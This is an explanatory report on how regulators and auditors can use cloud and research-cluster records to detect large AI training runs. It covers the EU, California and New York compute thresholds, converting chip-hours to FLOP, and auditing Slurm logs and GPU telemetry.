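# Monitoring University and Cloud Computing for Large AI Training Runs

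## Who runs the computers and what monitoring is for

Compute monitoring means using records from computing facilities to find out whether someone trained a large AI model, how big the job was and who ran it. Most of these records are routine bills, job logs, electricity readings and customer files, which cloud companies and research centres keep to charge customers, share out machines and trace faults. Auditors and regulators read the same records for evidence of large training runs. Several jurisdictions attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the authorities mostly learn about such models from the companies that make them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that developers have growing incentives to obscure what they do, and that the firms supplying the computers could act as a check on them.

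### What a training run is

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those weights. The model makes a prediction about a piece of data, and the software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats over an enormous body of data. Nearly all of the work consists of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number of FLOPs in a run is its training compute.

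The biggest runs are too large for any single chip. An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of AI), would need thousands of years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers divide the job among thousands of accelerators. Each chip handles a share of the data or of the model, and the chips have to combine their results before the next step can begin. A slow connection anywhere delays the rest, so the chips usually sit close together on a very fast network. Heim and colleagues put the size of 2024 clusters at thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators and treated a shared location as a requirement for large-scale training. Such a job is easier to monitor because it occupies a lot of expensive equipment in one place for weeks or months.

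Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns general knowledge from a large and varied dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, which doesn't change the weights.

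The balance between these stages has shifted. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article whose figures on models predate 2025, describes post-training as using far less compute than pre-training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as increasingly resource-intensive since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Each inference request takes little compute, but for a popular model the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A full data centre is therefore poor evidence of a training run. Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from inference, since much of its work is generating attempts, which uses the chips in a similar way.

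### Where a run can happen

A developer can own its accelerators, rent them or receive time on a public machine. The choice decides who ends up with the records.

| Where the chips are | Who holds the usage records | What an outsider can normally see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own data centre | The developer alone | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it or a law compels disclosure |
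| A large cloud company | The cloud company; the customer has its own bills and logs | Company-wide totals at most; a customer's records only with its consent or under legal authority |
| A smaller GPU cloud, or a reseller | A GPU cloud holds everything; a reseller may hold only the contract and the customer's name, while the chips' owner holds the machine logs | Little or nothing; with a reseller, a full picture needs both firms |
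| A university cluster | The university's research computing office | Whatever summaries the office publishes |
| A national research machine | The centre that operates it, and often the public body that grants time on it | Often a list of approved projects; rarely the job logs |

Monitoring cloud customers does not cover training that developers run on their own machines. This is a large gap, because the companies with the most money for training are also the best able to build data centres. Some companies are both cloud provider and developer. Google, for example, sells cloud computing and trains its own models. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the most advanced research took place at or with the hyperscalers, the few firms with the largest data centres. They wanted any rules to cover internal use too, so that a technology company could not avoid them by claiming it was not a customer.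 That would close the legal loophole, but the company would still be reporting on itself, using records it kept.

### What the records can answer

A monitor can ask for a usage audit, which covers job-level or customer-level records, or an aggregate report, which gives only the provider's totals over a period. Suppose a GPU cloud rents out 10 million chip-hours in a quarter (one chip-hour is one accelerator allocated for one hour). The aggregate report contains that figure and perhaps a breakdown by region, which is equally consistent with one enormous training run or a thousand small companies' routine work. A usage audit of the same quarter might show that one customer held 4,096 accelerators for 70 days without a break, or about 6.9 million chip-hours, and that the rest was spread among the other customers. The audit is much more informative, but it also exposes the records of customers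 who did nothing of interest. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar division, with anonymised totals used for policy-making and detailed records kept confidential at the provider unless enforcement or a court case requires them.

The monitor asks, roughly, whether there was a training run, how large it was, whose it was, what it was for, and whether the developer declared it.

Some of these questions are much easier to answer from records than others. Size is the easiest, since chip-hours can be converted into an estimate of FLOP. Heim and colleagues also judged that providers can likely tell large-scale training from inference using information they largely already have. Whether a provider knows whose run it is depends on how carefully it checked the customer at the outset. Purpose is hard to establish. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot confirm what data went into a run,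 or whether the developer tested the model for some danger, without looking at the customer's code and data. Data-centre logs alone cannot show whether a run was declared, so somebody has to compare the provider's records with what the developer told the regulator. For instance, if a developer explained heavy use as the training of several small models instead of one big one, the provider could check whether the pattern of use fits.

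### Why compute, and where the law draws the line

Regulators use compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model is because they can measure it and it correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's prediction error and the amount of compute, data and weights used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also lists practical advantages. Every developer needs compute and can estimate the amount before training starts, and a third party can verify it afterwards. Large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect students, most academics or small firms. Compute is less closely linked to specific skills than to prediction error. The article cites early versions of GPT-3, which could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which performance jumped. Some researchers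 attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored.

A compute threshold writes this into law by imposing duties above a given amount of compute. The European Union has the lowest general threshold now in law. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the model then counts as one with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Its criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of training as substitutes for a FLOP count. A data centre may well have these figures in its accounts and meter readings.

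California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure and nearly the same wording. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states impose their strictest requirements only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

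Published estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run. The two state laws also count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and the European count also includes compute used to make synthetic training data. A model can therefore be below a threshold by a published estimate but above it by the legal count. Anyone who finds the large pre-training job in usage records still has to find the smaller jobs that followed it.

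These threshold duties fall on the developer. (In the AI Act, "provider" means the company behind the model, not the owner of the chips.) Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that a firm that only hosts other people's models is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the first formal information requests, on 29 August, also went to model developers. New York also exempts its accredited universities, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. A very large training run on a university computer could therefore lawfully go undeclared.

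From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

### Where the signal is weak

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, the gain would be sixteenfold, and a developer could match an earlier 10^26 model with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25. Spending on compute also keeps rising, so a fixed threshold can cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would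 probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite calls from experts and EU governments. The Act obliges the Commission to amend the figure when necessary, but the consolidated text of July still has 10^25.

The second weakness concerns gains made after pre-training. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, collect examples of what they call non-model gains, meaning improvements that don't come from a better base model. One source is extra computation when the model is used. With a technique that combines many attempts at an answer, the small model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Other gains come from software built around the model, such as tools and teams of cooperating copies, or from specialised data that the developer never had. They accept that the base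 model still matters and want wider oversight to complement rules for models, not replace them.

Some of these gains are easier for a monitor to detect than others. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of hardware, shows up in the logs and counts towards the state thresholds. A more efficient algorithm makes the run smaller and harder to notice. Software built around a finished model may leave no training record.

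A narrow model trained with little compute could also be dangerous in some fields. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed very little compute compared with a frontier language model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, well below its general threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

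Monitors can use compute totals to pick out the few training runs that deserve a closer look, but they cannot tell from the total alone whether a run is dangerous.

### Four roles for the provider

While that order was still in force, Heim and colleagues asked how intermediary companies could help enforce such rules. They used banks as a model, because banks must know their customers, keep records and sometimes refuse transactions. They proposed four roles for these companies.

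As a securer, the provider protects its buildings and networks, and the models inside them, against theft. The paper describes existing defences as good enough against opportunists but not against well-funded, persistent attackers. As a record keeper, the provider stores information about customers and how they use the machines. The paper rates this as highly feasible because providers already do it for billing. A provider could hold these records until it receives a warrant, and a law might require prompt reports only for large training runs.

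The verifier actively checks the customer's identity, type of work and amount of compute against what the customer has claimed. For large jobs, the authors thought this was likely feasible too, given the data providers already collect. They listed detecting deliberate evasion, including splitting a run among several providers, as an open problem.

Finally, the provider can act as an enforcer by cutting off an account, or by refusing to start a very large run until the developer shows that it has notified the government. Closing an account is technically easy but commercially difficult, because the customer may be one of the provider's largest or a strategic partner, as OpenAI was to Microsoft and Anthropic was to Amazon and Google when the paper appeared. The paper argues for keeping enforcement separate from verification. A provider that found a violation could refer the case to the regulator,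 and a regulator with evidence from elsewhere could order a cut-off even if the provider's own checks had not prompted one.

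## Estimating training compute from usage records

Providers bill in chip-hours, but the legal thresholds are in FLOP, so a monitor has to convert one into the other. The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends on how much of the chips' capacity was used and at what numerical precision they ran, which bills don't record. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which proposed identity checks on large cloud customers, treated the conversion as an easy step.

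The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept two methods for estimating training compute, one starting from the hardware and the other from the model. The Commission wrote the guidelines for developers, but an auditor can use the same formulas. Developers should estimate their total compute before the main run begins and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing they will pass 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

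### From the hardware

For the hardware method, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

Take a customer who holds 1,024 H100s for 30 days:

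- 1,024 chips × 720 hours = 737,280 chip-hours, or about 2.65 × 10^9 chip-seconds.
- An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at full speed the chips would do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- At 40% utilisation they actually do about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP.

"16-bit" means that the chip stores each number in 16 binary digits. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so each format has its own peak speed. Manufacturers often also advertise a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Estimates for ordinary training should use the lower, "dense" speed.

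### From the model

The other method doesn't involve the chips at all. For most large language models the Commission's approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, explains the 6. To make a prediction, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Working back through the model to find out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes two operations plus four.

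The approximation is fairly good for large models. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open 70-billion-parameter language model that a Swiss team trained on 15 trillion tokens on the Alps supercomputer. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developers' more detailed estimate was 6.74 × 10^24, or 7% more.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the same passage. This omission matters more for small models trained on long passages. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 57.9 billion operations per token for a model with 8 billion parameters and passages of 8,192 tokens, whereas six times the parameter count is only 48.2 billion. But attention made up about 2% of the total for the model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), because the developers restricted the comparisons to tokens within the same document.

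Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P has to be the number of active parameters, as in the Beam report. Using the advertised total would overstate the compute, perhaps several times over.

### Which inputs the provider has

A provider knows how many chips it allocated, of which type and for how long, and it can look up their peak speeds. The customer also knows the number of parameters and tokens, the number format, and which of its jobs contributed to which model, but the provider normally doesn't.

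"Utilisation" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The figure a GPU reports, which the provider may well log, mostly shows that the chip was busy. The U in the formula is model FLOPs utilisation: tokens processed per second, times the operations each token requires, divided by the chip's peak operations per second. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that the GPU's reading can stay high while model FLOPs utilisation drops because the chip is waiting for data from memory. A dashboard reading of 95% therefore does not justify using 0.95 in the formula.

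If the customer declares the model's parameters and training tokens, the auditor can check the declaration by dividing the training compute they imply by the compute the chips could have delivered at peak speed. Suppose the customer with 1,024 H100s reports a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a believable 27% utilisation. If the customer reports only 2 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation is under 4%. The run may have gone badly, or the chips may have spent most of the month on something else, and the auditor can ask the customer which.

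### How many chip-hours reach a threshold

This table assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation throughout. The Beam report lists a dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second for the B300, a newer Nvidia chip.

| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | B300 chip-hours | Time on 10,000 B300s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 31,000 | 3 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | 310,000 | 31 hours |
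| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 3.1 million | 13 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 31 million | 129 days |

The top row matters in Europe because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language or text-prompted images or video. A thousand H100s reach that threshold in about three days.

One B300 hour counts as about 2.3 H100 hours here, so a provider's report of chip-hours needs to include the chip type. A reporting rule written in chip-hours would also need revising with each hardware generation.

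### How wide the error is

The 40% in these calculations is closer to a target than an average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%, and the Commission uses 50% in its examples. Actual runs can fall well below this. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady training, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts.

The main training run for Apertus used about 6 million GPU-hours on GPUs with about the same peak speed as an H100. Dividing the developers' FLOP estimate by the FLOP those GPUs could have performed in that time at peak speed gives a utilisation of roughly 32%.

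Much of the loss comes from chips waiting for each other. The handbook puts the overhead of exchanging results at 10–15% on as few as 64 GPUs. If a developer splits the model into stages, some chips also sit idle at the start and end of each batch, which can waste another 15–25%. Scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can also make it two or three times slower. The provider can at least see a job's placement in its own records.

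For large language models, a utilisation of 20% to 50% seems reasonable. At that range, the example run of 737,280 chip-hours used between 5.2 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%, which an outsider with only the chip-hours can't guarantee. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At the assumed 50% utilisation, its training compute is about 10^23 FLOP, roughly at the threshold for a general-purpose model, but at 20% it would be 4 × 10^22, well below the threshold.

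The range doesn't apply to every kind of AI. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% for a recommender model (software that ranks items for users) on six GPUs, and describes low values as common for such models. Assuming 40% for that model would give a compute estimate 28 times too high.

Usage records also include hours in which no useful training happened. Customers reserve chips and leave them idle while engineers fix a fault or prepare data. When a run crashes, the software goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps since then, and the provider bills for both attempts. The 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus exclude failures, downtime and early performance problems. Allowing for overheads, its developers thought a realistic schedule would be about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. A monitor who assumed 40% utilization over those hours would calculate 1.3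 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the run had passed the European threshold, although the developers' estimate was a third below that threshold.

For the follow-up model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports roughly 2 million GPU-hours in the logged training segments, while the whole project received 9 million. The logged figure excludes post-training, evaluation, trial experiments and idle reservations. On the usual assumptions, the logged segments come to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the whole allocation to 1.3 × 10^25. This difference is much larger than the uncertainty about utilisation, and an auditor can remove much of it by asking for job logs instead of allocation totals.

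### Why the number format matters for an upper bound

When the monitor only needs to rule out a very large run, it can assume that the chips ran at 100% utilisation with no idle time or failures, because the true figure can only be lower. The 1,024 H100s could have done at most 2.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations in 30 days, so those chip-hours alone were not enough for a run of more than 10^25 operations.

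To calculate the most compute a customer could have used, a monitor needs to know which number format the customer trained in. An H100's rated peak for 8-bit numbers is twice its 16-bit peak, and the Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. If a customer used 2 million H100-hours, the monitor can rule out a 10^25 FLOP run if the training was in 16-bit, where the ceiling is 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but not if it was in 8-bit, where the ceiling is 1.4 × 10^25.

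Newer chips also support 4-bit arithmetic, which is even faster. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* reports its 4-bit training speed as a percentage of the 16-bit peak and notes that the result can exceed 100%. A monitor that uses the 16-bit peak as a ceiling could therefore underestimate the compute used in such a run, even if it assumes perfect efficiency.

The safe choice is the peak speed of the fastest format the chip supports. On H100s, fewer than about 1.4 million chip-hours therefore can't reach 10^25 FLOP. On chips with a fast 4-bit mode, the ceiling is so high that it would rule out far fewer customers, and few real runs would come near it. Even in that paper's experiments, part of the model stayed in 16-bit. A customer can resolve the uncertainty by disclosing its model's parameter count and number of training tokens, because the model formula doesn't depend on the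 format.

Rated peaks aren't perfectly reliable either. *LLMQ* (2025) tested large matrix multiplications on smaller Nvidia cards. The L40S reached about 270 trillion operations a second out of an advertised 362 trillion, while the 5060 Ti reached up to 108% of its rated peak. Because a card can exceed its rated peak, a ceiling based on that figure should have a few per cent of slack.

### What a correct sum leaves out

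Even with the right utilisation and format, the auditor has calculated only the compute used by a set of jobs, while the legal requirement is based on the compute used to train a model.

The compute used to train one model can be spread across several jobs. *Apertus 1.5* reports about 1.5 million GPU-hours for continued pre-training of its 70-billion-parameter model. If utilisation matched the original run's 32%, this comes to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines, later training by the same developer belongs to the same model, so the original run's 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP also counts, for a total of about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. An audit of only the newer jobs would find about a fifth of that total.

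One reservation can also produce several models. In the EvoSkillRec experiments, one machine with eight GPUs trained up to eight candidate models at once, one on each GPU. Adding up the GPU-hours gives the compute for the whole experiment, which is more than any single model used.

Which activities count toward training compute is partly a policy choice. The European Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for a broader count because they worry that developers will use narrow definitions to make large projects look small.

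| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making private synthetic data | Counts, including samples the developer discards | Counts |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the final model | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Experiments whose results the developer discards | Don't count if only people learn from them | Count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Doesn't count | Counts |
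| Testing the finished model | Doesn't count | Exempt if its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |
| Training the existing weights from which the model starts | Counts | Exempt if somebody else released them openly and free |

The teacher model is probably the most important difference. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can produce a capable model with relatively little compute of its own. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which it partly learned. They supported the Commission's draft guidelines, which counted the compute used to train a teacher model. The final version excludes that compute but still counts what a teacher uses to generate private training data. Casper and colleagues also want developers to report the calculation for each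 activity separately. An auditor could match these figures to the jobs in a provider's log, which is hard to do with a single total.

Both formulas are hard to apply to reinforcement learning. Generating the model's attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the chip is often idle while data loads from memory, so assuming 40% utilisation would tend to overstate the compute. The Commission counts the weight updates, and its general principle presumably covers generating the attempts as well. The Commission excludes the training of any separate reward model, which learns to score the attempts.

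The Commission generally considers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model to be the legal provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model the size of Apertus, a third is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.6 million H100-hours on the usual assumptions. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original counts as a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The smaller amount is about 23,000 H100-hours, or a day's use of 1,024 chips.

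## Auditing a university or national research cluster

To learn how much compute went into one model, an auditor has to count all the chip-hours spent on that model and exclude the rest. Research clusters are well suited to this because researchers usually have to explain what they want the machine for before they get time on it, and a single program, the job scheduler, records nearly everything they run.

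### How researchers share a machine

To use a national machine, a research group submits a proposal describing the science, the software and the number of chip-hours it needs. If reviewers approve it, the centre opens a project account with an allocation of chip-hours to use within a set period. Campus clusters tend to be less formal. A professor may get an account for a whole group by filling in a short form, and the group then competes with other users for time.

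To run a program on the cluster's GPUs, users submit a job to the scheduler, stating how many GPUs they want, for how long, and which account to charge. The scheduler keeps the job in a queue and starts it when enough GPUs are free. The most common scheduler on research machines is Slurm, which the company SchedMD maintains.

The scheduler also stops any job that reaches its time limit. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of records from Perlmutter, a US national machine in California, where no job can run for more than 48 hours. A month-long training run therefore has to be split into a series of jobs. The software regularly saves the state of the model (a checkpoint), and each new job continues from the latest checkpoint.

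Most jobs are far too small to interest an auditor. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports 7,399 jobs over ten days on a Princeton research cluster, 95% of which requested a single GPU. On Perlmutter, 85% of the 75,703 jobs in the March 2025 data used one node, a computer with four GPUs. On both machines, the few large jobs took a disproportionate share of the computing time.

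### Which machines are large enough

The auditor can start with the size of the whole machine, which requires no job records. The table shows how long a training run would take if it used every GPU, in 16-bit arithmetic at the usual 40% utilisation. A machine's size in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s with the same total peak 16-bit speed. The first three rows are campus clusters. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the one at MIT, and *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* (Weakley, Michael and colleagues, 2023 conference paper) describes the one at Indiana University. The figures for the three European machines are their published sizes when they opened.

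| Machine | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TX-Gaia, MIT | 448 V100 | 57 | 52 days | 14 years |
| Big Red 200, Indiana | 256 A100 | 81 | 36 days | 10 years |
| Princeton research cluster | 319 A100 | 101 | 29 days | 8 years |
| Perlmutter, US | 7,168 A100 | 2,260 | 31 hours | 4 months |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 | 13 hours | 54 days |
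| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200 | 10,800 | 7 hours | 27 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 GH200 | 24,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

Campus and national machines differ so much that they need different audits. If the Princeton cluster ran nonstop for a year at full 16-bit speed, it would perform about 3.1 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European threshold for systemic risk. An auditor concerned only with that threshold could end the audit there, unless the university had trained part of the same model elsewhere. All seven machines could reach the lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

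The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) doesn't fit in the table because it includes many machines. Its pilot, which began in 2024, gives researchers time on computers at several national laboratories and universities, along with cloud credits from companies. A single project's records can therefore be spread across several sites.

### What the records contain

Slurm keeps one main record for each job and further records for the steps within it. The fields in its manual, as reproduced in DOKK's *sacct* and by LinuxCertif, cover most of what an auditor needs to know about who ran a job and how large it was. Open XDMoD, reporting software for computing centres, adds measurements of the machine as it runs. So does Jobstats, which Princeton developed and which produces a report on each job.

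| Tool | What it records | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slurm accounting | User, group, project account and job name; GPUs and nodes allocated; submission, start and end times; time limit; how the job ended; energy used, if the centre measures it | How hard the GPUs worked and what they computed |
| Open XDMoD with its job-performance module | Job records combined with measurements from each node, such as memory use and network traffic | GPU detail, unless the centre collects it |
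| Jobstats | The main Slurm details, plus GPU utilisation, GPU memory, power draw and temperature; network traffic for each node | The number format and the rate of useful arithmetic |

Open XDMoD logs its node measurements every 30 seconds. Jobstats records GPU readings for each job, but Princeton University lists the network traffic as a measurement of the node. If two jobs share a node, the auditor can't tell from the network figure which of them was exchanging data with other machines.

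None of the three tools records the model's parameter count or the number of training tokens.

### Working through the log

The audit begins with an export of the Slurm accounting log for the whole period. An administrator has to make or supervise the export, because SchedMD's default settings limit ordinary users to their own jobs. *SLURM ACCOUNTING (sacct)* (2019), a set of working notes from Old Dominion University, recommends keeping only records whose raw job number is a plain integer. This removes the entries for job steps, which would otherwise cause the same hours to be counted twice. Searching by job number can undercount hours, because Slurm returns only the most recent job with that number unless the request includes duplicates.

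The next calculation is GPUs times elapsed hours for every job, added up by project account. The totals by user can be misleading. Suppose that a campus cluster of A100s has a 48-hour limit and its log contains these four records:

| Job | User | Project | GPUs | Start | Hours | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88121 | A | chem-07 | 64 | 3 March, 09:00 | 48 | Time limit |
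| 88340 | A | chem-07 | 64 | 6 March, 14:10 | 48 | Time limit |
| 88592 | B | chem-07 | 64 | 9 March, 08:30 | 48 | Time limit |
| 88871 | B | chem-07 | 64 | 12 March, 17:00 | 31.3 | Completed |

A student may have started the run and a colleague finished it. User A used 6,144 chip-hours and user B about 5,100, for a project total of about 11,200. That total comes to 5 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 1.3 × 10^22 at full speed, both well below any threshold now in law. On a national machine, adding up a project's jobs in the same way could reveal that it had used enough compute to pass a threshold even though no single job stood out.

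To decide whether the four jobs were one training run, the auditor looks for the same project, a similar job name, the same number of GPUs and start times that follow the previous job's end. Ending at the time limit is only weak evidence, because 34% of all jobs in the Princeton data did so. Sheinberg and colleagues attribute many of these to users who underestimated how long their work would take, and some to interactive sessions or to jobs that save checkpoints and run until the scheduler stops them.

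Jobs separated by gaps may still belong to a single training run. The median wait for a multi-GPU job on the Princeton cluster was two days, so a rule that joined only jobs starting within an hour of each other would miss most continued runs there. Jobs that overlap in time are more likely to be training separate models, as when a group tests several settings for the same network. Users can settle whether the jobs form one run by showing the checkpoint files, whose dates should match the ends of the jobs.

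The auditor then compares the largest projects with their approved proposals. A project that holds 64 GPUs for a week isn't suspicious just because it belongs to a chemistry department. At Princeton, chemistry and chemical and biological engineering together reserved 61% of the GPU time, while computer science reserved 5%. The proposal should explain the software and the scale of the work, and if the project departs sharply from either, the auditor has good reason to ask its leader why. Research plans also change for ordinary reasons, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of misuse.

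### Telemetry for the largest jobs

For the few projects still in question, the auditor can use GPU telemetry, which often has to be matched to the log first. Perlmutter's readings include a time, node and GPU number but no job number, so Cankur and colleagues assigned each reading to the job Slurm had placed on that node at that time. This is straightforward when a job has the node to itself. When jobs share a node, the auditor also needs to know which GPU each job had. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a large academic cluster whose telemetry includes this information, with one reading per GPU every second.

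Weakley and colleagues found that the matching can go wrong. In Indiana's first version, two jobs running on the same node could each get credit for the work of both GPUs. Their system also stores its GPU readings in a comment field of the Slurm record and cuts them off at the field's limit of 65,535 characters. This affected very few jobs, but the jobs most likely to exceed the limit are long ones on many GPUs, which an auditor most wants to see.

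Telemetry is most useful for replacing the assumed 40% with a measurement. Ordinary utilisation readings can't provide one because, as Sheinberg and colleagues point out, a program using only one of an A100's 108 groups of processing cores can show up as 100% utilisation. On a finer measure, utilisation averaged 29% across the whole Princeton cluster and below 5% for half of the single-GPU jobs.

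A better approach is to record the fraction of time each type of arithmetic unit is active. Cankur and colleagues multiplied these fractions by the chip's peak speed to estimate its operations per second. Training in 16-bit mostly uses the tensor units, which multiply blocks of numbers. If those units had been active 25% of the time in the chem-07 jobs, the total would be about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^21. The estimate is still somewhat uncertain, because a unit can be active without working at its full rate, and the tensor units handle several number formats with different peak speeds.

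An auditor shouldn't copy the data cleaning in these studies. Cankur and colleagues removed all jobs from staff accounts, because these are often tests or maintenance, and all jobs with average utilisation below 1%. Those filters make sense in a study of typical research use, but in an audit, excluding staff jobs would exempt the employees with the most access to the machine.

Many centres don't have this telemetry for past jobs. Princeton had four large clusters and more than 500 GPUs, but according to Princeton Research Computing (2023), it had no tool for monitoring GPU jobs before Jobstats. Weakley and colleagues estimated that their survey of computing centres reached over 300 institutions. Only eleven replied, and eight of those tracked GPU utilisation in some way. The centres that replied were probably more interested in the subject than the rest.

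The computing and storage needed to collect the data don't seem to be the main obstacle. The Princeton tool took ten readings a second from every GPU and used about 0.9% of one processor core on each node. It produced 1.5 gigabytes per node per day, or about 130 gigabytes a day for the cluster. Training runs last for days, so an audit could take readings less often, such as every ten seconds as on Perlmutter, and collect far less data.

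### Recognising software from telemetry

Research computing staff have tried for years to infer what a job was doing from its measurements, mostly to help users and buy suitable machines. Gallo, White and colleagues at the University at Buffalo found that widely used scientific programs leave characteristic signatures in job records and performance data, and that machine learning could use these signatures to classify jobs.

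Tang and colleagues turned the task into a public competition. They ran 3,430 training jobs on TX-Gaia, labelled each with one of 26 types of neural network, and asked competitors to identify the type from 60 seconds of GPU readings. The readings covered seven measures, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power draw. Their best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It was correct in 93.02% of cases with readings from the middle of the job. With readings from the first minute, its accuracy fell to 81.80%, probably because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. MIT set competitors a target of 95% and suggested that classification could help operators notice unauthorised use.

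An auditor can't take the 93% as a detection rate for large training runs. Every labelled job was AI training, so the classifier never had to distinguish training from inference or from a physics simulation. The networks were image models, small language models and models for molecules and other graphs, all older than current large language models. A job on several GPUs also produced several series of readings. If some of these went into building the classifier and others into testing it, the test was easier than identifying a new job.

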